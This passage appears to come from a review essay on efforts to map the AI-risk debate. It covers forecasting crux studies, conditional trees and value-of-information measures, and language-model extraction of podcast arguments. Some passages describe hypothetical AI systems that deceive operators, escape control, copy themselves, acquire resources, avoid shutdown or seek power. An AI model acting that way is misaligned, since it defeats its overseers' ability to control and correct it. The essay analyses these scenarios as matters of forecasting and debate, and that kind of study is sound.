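| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

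The question in the first row did the most to bring the groups together. It concerns whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities in leading models. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

In one pair of forecasters, under the aliases Blake and Yael, Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

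| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The study combined their two probabilities of a "yes" into 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

which is about one point less than before. On the study's own logarithmic measure of disagreement, the question would close 5.35% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 points by applying the percentage directly to the original gap.

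This small figure averages two large changes in opposite directions. A "no" would close about 15% of the gap, while a "yes" would widen it by a third. On Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap in percentage points would not shrink, because a consistent forecaster's possible future estimates must average to the present one. The expected narrowing comes from using a lower probability of "yes" than Yael's. During the project, one sceptic saw a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and concluded by the same reasoning that it was already too low.

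Some information would drive the groups further apart. If the named alignment researchers did not become less worried, the concerned participants would become more worried, while the median sceptic would not change their view either way. For the median pair on this question, the expected disagreement would grow by about 10%.

The median participant in each group would learn nothing from whether the American economy grows by 4% a year, whether the government requires tests before companies deploy AI, or whether researchers publish four examples of AI pursuing convergent instrumental goals. The last result is surprising because instrumental convergence is important to the case for AI risk. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged them. The question's wording may therefore have made it a poor test of the idea.

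No single question could have closed most of the gap. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% averages out to 0.1% even if every other answer would lower the estimate to zero. The study also did not ask how people would respond to several answers together, so the 5% figure does not estimate what all the cruxes could explain.

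### More agreement over a thousand years

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned forecaster gave 88%. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

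The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI halving the population or making most people's lives very bad:

| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) singled out the sceptics' figure as thought-provoking. It suggests that the groups disagree more about when advanced AI will become dangerous than about whether it will. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

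However, this comparison changes the definition of disaster as well as the period. The wider definition alone raises the sceptics' estimate for the years before 2100 from 0.12% to 7.6%. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. The two groups therefore disagree about more than whether a disaster this century would leave a few survivors. Nobody has shown that forecasters can make useful predictions about later centuries.

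### How a conditional tree works

In the first study, the people who disagreed also helped to write the questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute instead individually interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each gave a probability that AI would help to reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability significantly. A later event had to be at least 10% likely assuming an earlier one had happened, so the answers formed a tree.

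Here is a small tree with made-up numbers, based on two of the questions that came out of the interviews:

```
Extinction: 10%
 |
By 2030, does AI seriously restrict many people's lives,
for example by freezing their assets for a year?
 |
 |-- YES (chance 20%): extinction rises to 20%
 |     |
 |    By 2050, do developers try to shut down an expensive AI
 |    because it has sought power?
 |     |-- YES (chance 50%): extinction 30%
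 |     |-- NO  (chance 50%): extinction 10%
 |
 |-- NO (chance 80%): extinction falls to 7.5%
       |
      The same question about 2050
       |-- YES (chance 25%): extinction 15%
       |-- NO  (chance 75%): extinction 5%
```

The tree resembles an influence diagram, but it includes events based on how much someone would learn from them about the risk of extinction, even if they aren't steps towards it. A treaty, a test result or a change in experts' opinions could all appear.

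The institute measures how informative a question is by its value of information (VOI). If *C* is a "yes" to the question and *U* is the final catastrophe, then

VOI = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*)),

where D measures how far a new probability *q* has moved from an old one *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log₁₀(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log₁₀((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

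For the first question in the tree, D is 0.0193 if the answer is yes and 0.0016 if it is no, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0193 + 0.8 × 0.0016 = 0.0052. A question whose answer revealed whether extinction would happen would have the maximum VOI, 0.1 × log₁₀(1 / 0.1) + 0.9 × log₁₀(1 / 0.9) = 0.141. The first question's VOI is 3.7% of that maximum.

Dividing by the maximum makes it easier to compare people with very different views. Before this division, even a perfect question scores only 0.0034 for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, because they have little uncertainty to remove, compared with 0.24 for someone who puts it at 25%.

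### Tree questions against popular questions

The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters answered. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of them with ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (*p* = 0.025). Among questions due in 2050 or 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

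The best tree question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It was worth 6.3% of the maximum, while the best platform question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, was worth 0.28%. The interviews also produced a larger share of questions about alignment and concrete harms. Platform users were more interested in how fast AI would progress.

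The interviews were expected to produce better questions because they were designed to find ones that help predict extinction, and the platforms did not choose theirs for that purpose. The eight judges were also relatively sceptical superforecasters, and more worried people might rank the questions differently. The method does seem to find better questions, but it takes a lot of labour.

Even the best questions left most of the uncertainty unresolved. In the adversarial collaboration, each participant's most informative question scored a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These scores measure how much one person would learn. Blake and Yael's 5% measures how much closer two people's views would become, and a question can teach both people a lot without bringing their views any closer.

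### What the cruxes left unexplained

The most informative short-run question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it adds very little to an argument map, because it shows that a superforecaster would respond to some future evidence without showing what that evidence might be or which claim it would support.

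Participants also disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would be evidence for or against catastrophe. Ten of the 22 said that growth of more than 15% in the world economy in a single year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would require AI powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI. On Kialo, the claim would have to be listed as either a pro or a con. A mapmaker could give each line of reasoning its own box, but a single arrow would misrepresent about half the participants.

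The groups also had different starting points. Sceptics tended to think extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants often thought it was *survival* that required many things to go right. They expected a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one, as people have driven many large animals to extinction. An argument map could include "long theoretical arguments about new technology are usually wrong" as an undercut in a single box, but for a sceptic it would weaken almost every link on the map.

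The study inferred the influence of background judgments from what participants wrote and did not measure it, so the results do not show that these judgments account for the other 95% of the gap. Some of the gap may depend on events after 2030, on combinations of questions, or on better cruxes that nobody proposed. The results are still evidence against the hope that people who list their cruxes will find that their disagreement depends on one or two near-term facts.

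The individual rankings are less reliable than that general result. With only eleven people in each group, resampling the participants often changed the order, especially among the sceptics' weaker questions. Answers also depended on how long people thought. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, a "yes" raised their median estimate to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, a "yes" lowered it to 17%.

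People may not respond to events as they predict. Concerned participants generally did not expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, but several lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. Almost all the crux questions in the collaboration have deadlines around 2030. *Conditional Trees* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, opened ten of the tree questions to other forecasters, with an end date of 2100.

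The question about METR could be answered "yes" at any time, but the "no" that would bring Blake and Yael closer together cannot come before the end of 2030. The two groups might also interpret a "yes" differently. One sceptic objected that an AI could have the three abilities only barely, and that discovering them would probably lead people to improve their safeguards.

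## Maps of the debate extracted by language models

Robert Horn's team spent years extracting 801 arguments from books and articles, and the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people one at a time to find its questions. Language models can do much of this reading far more cheaply, but the resulting map is useful only if its boxes contain what people argued and its links join arguments that really conflict.

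*Why They Disagree*, by the organisation researchers Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, uses three language models to map what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast have said about AI risk. The guests include AI researchers, executives and critics, and the interviews usually last two or three hours. The first version, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes. A 2026 revision covered 491 and used newer versions of two of the models.

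### From an interview to a chain of premises

The procedure has four steps:

1. *Summary.* GPT-4.1 divides each transcript into segments of 10 to 20 minutes. Two "workers", versions of DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarise what the guest said about AI's risks and effects. GPT-4.1 compares both summaries with the transcript and merges them.
2. *Extraction.* Each worker lists the guest's conclusions with the premises for each, then reviews its own list. GPT-4.1 chooses the better list or combines the two.
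3. *Sorting.* The models assign each conclusion to one or more topics and label it optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each.
4. *Comparison.* Within a topic, the models pair optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and look for the premises on which they conflict.

Every premise belongs to one of five types:

| Type | What it asserts | Example from the extracted chains |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet. (Eliezer Yudkowsky) |
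| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually. (Yann LeCun, AI researcher) |
| Causal | One thing brings about another | Automation produces gaps in wealth. (Ray Dalio, investor) |
| Definitional | What a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science. (Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist) |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Replacing human contact with AI in dating is undesirable. (Andrew Huberman, neuroscientist) |

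Premises can lead to other premises, combine with them or evaluate them. In the first version, the "combine" link can mean either that an argument needs all the premises or that any one is enough, depending on context. Barrett and Baum's undecided "AND/OR?" gate had the same ambiguity.

The models also add unstated premises that a speaker's argument seems to need. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent AI safety would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more. The models add the premise that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Yampolskiy would probably accept this premise, and stating it makes his argument easier to examine.

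The comparison step has three tests. The first is whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If so, the models should not count the pair as a disagreement. The second identifies which premises conflict and the type of conflict. The third is whether one difference would disappear if the speakers settled another. Differences that depend on no others are called "roots", and the rest are called "derivative".

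A root resembles a crux, but the Forecasting Research Institute identified cruxes by asking people what would change their minds. A root is based on a language model's guess, from a few sentences, about how two people would respond to a hypothetical conversation.

### What the comparison found

The revised version compares arguments about existential risk, employment and personal relationships:

| | Existential risk | Employment | Relationships |
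|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of chains compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that the models say disagree | 7,526 (82%) | 869 (37%) | 265 (26%) |
| All three models consistent about this | 86% | 76% | 73% |
| Both workers put the conflict on exactly the same premises | 60% | 57% | 55% |

The figure for employment is low. Optimists and pessimists about jobs often do not contradict each other, perhaps because the optimists are talking about new work and the pessimists about people who lose their old work.

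The pairs amount to far fewer independent observations than their total, because each conclusion appears in many of them. Pairing 100 optimistic conclusions with 92 pessimistic ones would produce 9,200 pairs from only 192 conclusions. The researchers account for this by resampling conclusions instead of treating every pair as a separate observation.

The researchers conclude that people disagree about existential risk mainly because they disagree about causes, especially whether designers can anticipate how a complex system will behave. The dispute over employment is about whether AI, like earlier technologies, will create more jobs than it destroys. They relate both disputes to different views of the limits of human reason, and found little disagreement about values in either. The revised version gives values a larger role in the debate over relationships.

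The finding about values is plausible for existential risk, but the topic alone makes it likely. Few people defend human extinction, so people who disagree about whether AI could cause it will rarely argue about whether it would be bad. Values will probably matter more when people discuss how much risk to accept in return for medical or economic benefits.

Podcast guests are also an unusual group. In the first version, 88% of those who discussed AI risk were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60%. The guests also spoke at different times. The comparison of Dalio with OpenAI's Sam Altman on employment uses episodes 54 and 367, so part of the difference could come from changes in AI between the two recordings.

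### What the reviewers checked

Two doctoral students, trained by one of the researchers, extracted chains by hand from 30 of the summaries, then judged what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the November 2025 output, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains and reported arguments that the models had missed. In the June 2026 output, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented.

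This is good evidence that the later output follows the summaries. But language models also wrote the summaries. If a summary changed a guest's "might" to "will", the chain could match the summary exactly and still misreport the guest. Checking for this requires comparing the chains with the transcripts. Other people could do this, because the researchers published their prompts and code, and the code can download the episodes.

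The size of a map also depends on the software. The same 30 summaries produced 109 chains in the first round and 200 in the second, so the number of extracted arguments partly reflects how finely the models divide them.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng predicted that AI and the internet would concentrate wealth and power. One student listed this prediction as a separate conclusion, but the models listed it as a premise for another conclusion, that debates about aligning advanced AI are a distraction. The student reasonably accepted this, since two people might also divide the argument differently. Still, someone searching the map's conclusions for arguments about inequality would miss the prediction.

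The students reviewed the extraction. For the comparison step, the researchers report how often the models agreed with one another, but models that agree could all be making the same mistake.

### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

Andreessen and Yudkowsky appeared on separate episodes. From Andreessen's, the models extracted the conclusion that arguments about superintelligent AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern. From Yudkowsky's, they extracted the conclusion that a sufficiently intelligent, misaligned AI will be able to deceive its operators, escape and pursue its goals without human control. They found two root differences:

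```
ANDREESSEN                           YUDKOWSKY

A two-way link labeled "1" connects the claim that arguments for existential risk have no testable content with the claim that the critical moment is when an AI can deceive its operators or get past security measures.

They imagine an AI able              An AI that understands its
to destroy the world but  <-- 2 -->  surroundings and finds
derailed by bugs or blind            security flaws can reach
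rule-following.                      the internet.
```

According to *Why They Disagree*, the first difference is about whether the arguments have testable content, and the second about whether the escape story is coherent. The models compared the extracted chains, not the recordings, so the chains are the first place to check these claims.

The extracted premises support only Andreessen's half of the comparison. The first difference in the models' output includes the claim that Yudkowsky describes a "specific, testable scenario", but none of his seven extracted premises mentions testing. A scenario can be specific without anyone knowing how to test it. A better answer to Andreessen would be the forecasters' question of whether testers will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because it specifies an observation and a deadline.

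The second difference concerns how the AI could reach the internet, which does not address Andreessen's complaint that the imagined AI is brilliant and foolish at the same time. The relevant reply is the orthogonality thesis, which allows a brilliant AI to have a foolish goal, but Yudkowsky's extracted chain does not include it.

The pair arguably fails the first test too. Yudkowsky's conclusion describes what a misaligned AI could do if somebody built one. A person could accept that and still agree with Andreessen that there is no good scientific reason to expect such a system. The second step applies a stricter test meant to catch such mistakes, but it found no conflict in only 49 of the 7,526 pairs on existential risk.

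The same problem affects a published example about relationships, which the researchers use to illustrate a conflict of values. Eugenia Kuyda, whose company makes a companion chatbot, concludes that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman concludes that the growing presence of AI on dating apps is worrying because real human contact is preferable. Many people would accept both conclusions.

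The models treated arguments on the same subject from opposing camps as though they answered each other. Yoshimi's conditions for a dispute would have helped, since neither of Yudkowsky's two premises negates either of Andreessen's. Horn's team tried to avoid this mistake by looking for authors who said whom they were answering.

In the models' output, the men's disagreement over whether AI could plausibly kill everyone derives from the second difference. By the test for roots, that disagreement should disappear if they agreed that the escape story was coherent. But people regularly find a story coherent and still think it very unlikely.

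### Extra premises and repeated objections

The models supplied six of Andreessen's ten premises themselves. One of them, that the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim, fills a gap in his argument. Three others are conclusions: that the arguments for risk are unfalsifiable speculation, that they are scientifically unsound, and that they are unfounded speculation. The last nearly repeats the conclusion it is supposed to support. The models label all three "factual", although the scheme reserves that label for claims the speaker gives no reasons for.

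These mistakes can affect the statistics. The researchers test whether people disagree about facts more often than expected by comparing the share of disagreements that are factual with the share of premises in the two chains that are factual. For this pair, 9 of the 17 premises are factual, or 53%. Without the three conclusions, the share would be 6 of 14, or 43%. If many chains contain the same error, the expected share of factual disagreements will be too high, and disagreements about facts will seem less important than they are.

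In the first version, the models also gave each premise a score out of 100 for certainty that it was present. One of LeCun's unstated premises, that scenarios based on false assumptions about technology are implausible, received 85, while his explicit claim that intelligence does not inherently lead to a desire for domination received 80. Because an unstated premise scored higher than a stated one, the score is a poor guide to what a reader should check.

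Repetition is a separate problem. The comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy lists three supposedly independent roots, two of which use the same premise of Yampolskiy's:

| LeCun | Yampolskiy's reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| People could use good AI systems against rogue ones. | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance. | Causal |
| Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance. | Factual |

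This is one objection with two targets. If the men agreed about whether people could recover from a failure, both differences would probably shrink. But the models count the objection twice, under different types.

Even so, comparing the two chains is useful. LeCun argues that people can manage the risks as AI develops, while Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee safety permanently. Both could be right, in which case they need to discuss how much assurance is enough. The models treat this difference as a result of other disagreements, but it may be a better starting point than any of the three roots they identify.

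### Turning texts into probability networks

Valentin Jakob Meyer's master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, submitted in May 2025, tried to go beyond a chain of premises and estimate the probability of its conclusion. His system, AMTAIR, uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. These resemble influence diagrams, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of answers at the nodes that point to it.

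Meyer wanted to automate the kind of work that the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project had done by hand. His chapter *AMTAIR* describes five stages:

1. The system collects documents, puts them in a common format and identifies passages that contain arguments.
2. Language models turn those passages into structured claims and links.
3. The system refines and validates the result and prepares it for calculation.
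4. It builds the network, including the probability tables.
5. It displays the network so that users can explore it.

Another chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, uses Carlsmith's model of power-seeking AI as its example. Carlsmith's report is unusually easy to convert because he numbered his premises and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true. A program can copy those probabilities, but most essays on AI risk don't give any, so somebody else has to supply them.

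A node needs one probability for each combination of answers to its inputs, so a node with three yes-or-no inputs needs eight and a node with five needs 32. An essay might discuss two or three of those combinations. If a language model fills in the rest, readers could easily mistake its guesses for the author's views, just as they could mistake an added premise for something Andreessen said. A fair test of accuracy would score the links and the numbers separately, because a program could copy every number correctly and still connect the wrong claims.

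In *Discussion*, Meyer also suggests adding a node for the common cause of steps that tend to happen together. For example, the culture of AI research might influence both progress in capabilities and investment in safety. Another option is a copula, a mathematical function that makes quantities vary together without changing the probabilities of each one alone. Modellers could also build several networks with different assumptions, or calculate the highest and lowest results that the probabilities allow.

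The last option is easy to apply to the made-up example from the start. Once people have built far more capable AI, the chance of conflicting goals is 0.3 and the chance that AI can take control is 0.5. If a text gives only those two figures, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0, if they never occur together, to 0.3, if conflicting goals arise only where AI can take control. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance that people build such AI gives a range of 0 to 0.24. The single figure of 0.12 assumes that conflict and control are independent, which may not be in the text. Showing the range would be more faithful to the text, but less useful to a funder.

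### Maps of unclear authorship

Longterm Wiki's *AI Accident Risk Cruxes*, last edited in January 2026, covers the questions that divide researchers on AI accidents. Its metadata lists no author but has a field called "llmSummary", which suggests that a language model wrote at least the summary. It is unclear how much of the rest a person wrote or checked.

Nobody seems to have checked the page's list of links carefully. The "official website" link leads to an entry about a game called *Accident* in Namu Wiki, a Korean online encyclopedia. The Wikipedia link leads to the accident triangle, a theory about industrial injuries. A program probably matched the word "accident", and anyone who opened either link would have seen the mistake immediately.

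The metadata also lists a quality score of 67 for the page and a "suggested" quality of 93, along with 6.8 for rigour and 7.5 for completeness. It includes no explanation for the gap between the first two scores. None of the four scores shows which claims someone has checked against their sources.

The probabilities are more likely to mislead readers than the links are. On whether training will produce mesa-optimisers, the learned optimisers that the 2019 diagram asked about, the page repeats the ranges 35–55% and 15–25%, but their meaning changes:

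| Part of the page | 35–55% | 15–25% |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Some researchers' probability that learned optimisers will emerge | Other researchers' probability of the same thing |
| Diagram | The probability that they will emerge | The probability that they will not |

According to the overview, the more sceptical researchers put the chance that learned optimisers will *not* emerge at 75–85%, but the diagram gives 15–25%. Elsewhere on the page, a middle position, "possible but uncertain", is listed at 30–40%. The midpoints of the three ranges are 45%, 35% and 20%, which add up to 100%, as though they were shares of a single total. The page cites surveys as the source of its ranges, but the survey results it lists are about the probability of catastrophe. Someone who copied "35–55%" into an influence diagram would have a precise-looking range without knowing what it measured.

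Another range, the page's 20–30% for the median risk estimate of AI safety researchers, appears to combine answers to two different questions. The page's table lists a median of 20% for catastrophe from too little safety research and 30% for catastrophe from a failure in deployment. If the range comes from these two medians, it does not express uncertainty about a single estimate.

The authorship of the debate tree that contained the AlphaGo objection is also unclear. Its root claim is that AI poses an existential risk to humanity. One entry is the argument that nobody can fully specify unacceptable behaviour, so an AI will find loopholes in approximate rules, and another is the same argument in slightly different words. Two entries compare publishing the details of a powerful AI with publishing the DNA sequence of a deadly virus. Fossil-fuel and drug companies appear three times as examples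 of firms that put profit before public safety.

Repetition like this would be easy to explain if a program had extracted the entries from several texts without merging them, but it does not prove that one did, because people repeat one another too. Kialo's moderators check for duplicate points for this reason. A language model could suggest likely duplicates to such moderators, but a person should still decide which entries to merge, because two similar sentences may differ in a single word, such as "could" or "will", that changes what a critic has to show.

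## Why the maps were little used

People can read a map without leaving any trace, so nobody knows how many readers these projects had. Better evidence of their use is what later writers built on each project, how many people commented on it, and how long anyone kept it up to date.

| Project | Who built on it | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|
| Horn's maps (1998) | Open University researchers and Benn, who used them to test software | An editable online copy from 2007 |
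| Fault tree for superintelligence (2016) | Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, who used it to compare Bostrom with Goertzel | 2017, when they added probabilities |
| Diagram of alignment hypotheses (2019) | The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) | 2022, as part of MTAIR's larger model |
| MTAIR (2021–22) | Meyer, whose thesis adopted its method | 2023, when a numerical model appeared under its name |
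| Carlsmith's six premises (2021) | Bates, the makers of the 2023 model, and Meyer | 2022, when Carlsmith raised his estimate |

Most of this reuse came from people who were already making maps or models, and often from the original makers. Barrett and Baum applied their own fault tree. Cottier worked on the 2019 diagram and then on MTAIR, and two of the three people behind the 2023 model had worked on MTAIR. The researchers who took up Horn's maps studied argumentation, not machine thought. Carlsmith's premises, which he published in a long prose report, are the exception, because people with no part in the report reused and recalculated them.

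The other signs are weaker. MTAIR's eight posts drew 26 comments, 25 of them on three posts. Kialo reported over a million votes in July 2023, an average of about 1.4 for each of the site's 720,000 claims.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an official survey of the evidence for policymakers, written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Its foreword credits new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios and forecasts. The institute's work has therefore reached official readers, but the foreword doesn't mention the cruxes it collected from forecasters.

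The maps were therefore little used in the sense that few people seem to have consulted one when arguing or making decisions about AI. However, the 2019 diagram and Carlsmith's premises did serve as starting points for other people's models.

Harrison Durland, who had discussed richer maps with the MTAIR team, asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum why so few of them mapped arguments. Several of the explanations below come from their answers, which are the opinions of a handful of people. Some of them had tried the tools and given up, so their accounts of why they stopped are reasonably credible.

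### Credit and control

One respondent who had experimented with Kialo thought mapping was bad for careers. An essayist can get credit for restating a familiar point in a striking way, and can choose what to emphasise. On a shared map, the restatement is a duplicate, and somebody else decides where the original point belongs. Another respondent observed that professors write what earns them citations and jobs, whatever format readers would prefer.

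Nobody has tested this explanation, but Arbital's shortage of willing writers supports it. Lack of control also seems to have discouraged the reader who gave up rebuilding the 2019 diagram because it was someone else's.

Wikipedia does not fit this explanation well. Joyce points out in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work* that volunteers there structure and source contested claims, despite their well-known edit wars. Wikipedia's articles carry no bylines, and strangers rewrite them freely, so people will sometimes work for little credit and less control. However, a Wikipedia editor writes ordinary prose and can improve an article in five minutes, while someone who adds a claim to a map must first find its place among hundreds of others.

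### Maps are hard work to read

The same Kialo user found its debates less pleasant to read than ordinary argument. Some claims had an overwhelming number of objections, while others lacked obvious ones, and the votes on impact did little to show which points mattered. Another participant noted that text presents points one after another, a form probably inherited from speech. This helps the reader because the author has to decide what comes first.

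This explanation has better support than the one about credit, because readers of the projects made similar complaints. Many scholars who saw Horn's maps asked what the answer was. One reader of MTAIR's posts called them long and dense, and another could not find a legible copy of the whole diagram. The Society Library, a nonprofit that maps public controversies, has mapped the dispute over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Joyce, who runs the Society Library, says this map is too large to display on a screen.

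Mapmakers could make maps easier to read by showing each reader only a small part. *Research reality graphing to support AI policy and more* suggests that a policymaker might start from a single question, such as whether to support American regulation of AI interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems), and open only the branches that look relevant. AI Impacts' nested pages work in a similar way and are much easier to read than Horn's sheets, but AI Impacts never reached a verdict on most of the scenarios. Better presentation would help readers, but someone would still have had to assess those scenarios.

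### Structure fixed too early

Software often makes people specify how their ideas fit together before they know. In the worst case, according to *Tenfold*, a retrospective by Ink & Switch, a research lab that designs software tools, the structure does not exist or rests on false assumptions, and the user has to enter bogus information to continue. *Tenfold* refers readers to "Formality Considered Harmful", in which the computer scientists Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall drew on experience with interactive systems that prompt people for formal structure.

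The lesson comes from other kinds of software, but it closely fits several of the AI projects. Barrett and Baum had to label a gate "AND/OR?", MTAIR sorted breakthroughs into categories without defining what counted as one, and Kialo requires users to file each claim as a pro or a con even if it could support either side.

Ink & Switch's remedy is to start with loose, informal material and add structure gradually. MTAIR moved in this direction when its own members sorted cards into piles before it asked any experts for probabilities. Horn went further by keeping his links deliberately vague, and his team finished its maps. But philosophers did not go on to conduct the debate on the finished maps, so the difficulty of adding structure early better explains why some maps were hard to complete than why people ignored the complete ones.

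### Maps that nobody keeps up

A printed map starts to go out of date as soon as it is published, and the online projects also stopped being updated. AI Impacts last edited its top page on existential risk in July 2024. MTAIR's budget for AI development starts from the most expensive project of 2021.

Joyce reports that the Diablo Canyon map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 references. It took roughly 8,000 hours of human research, or about an hour and twenty minutes per item. Work stopped when the grant ran out, before the map was finished.

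At the same rate, adding 500 items a year would take about 680 hours, roughly a third of a full-time job. An organisation that valued the map could afford that, but somebody would have to pay for it every year, and funders usually support fixed-term projects. MTAIR's first funding lasted one year.

Essays also go out of date, but people keep reading them. Carlsmith's report is about as old as MTAIR's posts, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* still discussed it in 2025. Age does more damage to a map, particularly for a reader who wants to know whether an objection has had a reply. Readers know that an old essay is one person's view at the time, but on an old map a claim with nothing under it looks unanswered even if someone answered it last year. Ageing does not explain why a map had few readers when it was new.

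### Reasons that experts cannot write down

*Epistemic Legibility* (2022), by a blogger named Elizabeth, calls reasoning legible when other people can easily check it. It contrasts the claim "Historically, England was rich" with a made-up figure for English GDP in 1700 that comes with a named method and a named set of tax records. The figure is probably wrong, but a critic can find out why. A good argument map would make reasoning legible in this sense.

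In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that experts often cannot do this for the reasoning that matters most. He uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo as his model. One part of AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, which a person can read. The other part, a neural network trained on an enormous number of earlier games, estimates how promising a position is, and nobody can trace a particular estimate back to particular games.

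On this account, people also reach conclusions through something like the network and then produce an argument that resembles the search. An expert might conclude that AI is very dangerous mainly from a trained feeling, and afterwards think of a tidy argument for it. Refuting the argument would not change the expert's mind, because the conclusion never depended on it. *Limits to Legibility* places some of the main disagreements about alignment in this category. The difference between Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, often comes down to "taste", which affects how much weight each gives to an argument and how good or bad he thinks a future situation would be.

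Pressure to explain everything may even do harm. A Go master who played only the moves he could justify would play worse. An expert under the same pressure might invent weak justifications, lose an argument about them, and so discard a sound judgment.

Commenters on the post saw a serious problem with the comparison. Go masters have won and lost many games, which gave them a chance to train their intuitions and lets outsiders check their expertise. No one has had such practice with superintelligent AI. One reply was that outsiders can check whether someone has often been among the first to make good arguments about AI. Such a record is some evidence of ability, but a person who is good at producing arguments may not be good at predicting what unprecedented machines will do.

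MTAIR's work is a partial counterexample. The team traced one of the disputes between Yudkowsky and Christiano to unstated beliefs about how hard intelligence is to improve, and gave that question its own place in the model. So mapping did turn some of the "taste" into a claim people could discuss, although it did not explain why each man held his belief.

The forecasters' adversarial collaboration fits Kulveit's account better, because participants could list the other group's best arguments and still barely changed their estimates. But even if he is right, experts who cannot state their reasons in a map cannot state them in an essay either. His account explains why a map might fail to settle a disagreement, not why writers would choose prose over a map.

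### Unfamiliar, or unnecessary

Some of Durland's respondents thought that people had not heard of argument mapping or did not know why it was useful. Another compared adopting a mapping system to learning a new language. Classroom evidence gives this comparison some support. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder report that courses with intensive mapping practice raise critical-thinking scores by around 0.8 standard deviations, but a busy researcher who opens a mapping program for the first time has not had that practice.

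Ignorance of mapping is still a poor explanation for its limited use in the AI debate, because many of the people involved knew about it and had opinions on it. When someone asked for a tool to make *epistemic maps for ai debates or for other issues*, one person suggested Ameliorate, DebateMap and Whysaurus, and was also building a fourth tool, Fences, and a page to compare them all. Joyce counts about 168 projects for improving debate. In *Graphical Argument Analysis*, Homer-Dixon and Karapin (1989) had already proposed mapping to scholars in Durland's own field, international relations, using a graphing program written at MIT.

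These examples suggest that people had plenty of mapping tools, but the tools contained very little to read. One of Durland's respondents made this complaint about the existing systems, and another said that an article in favour of mapping should include some well-mapped arguments.

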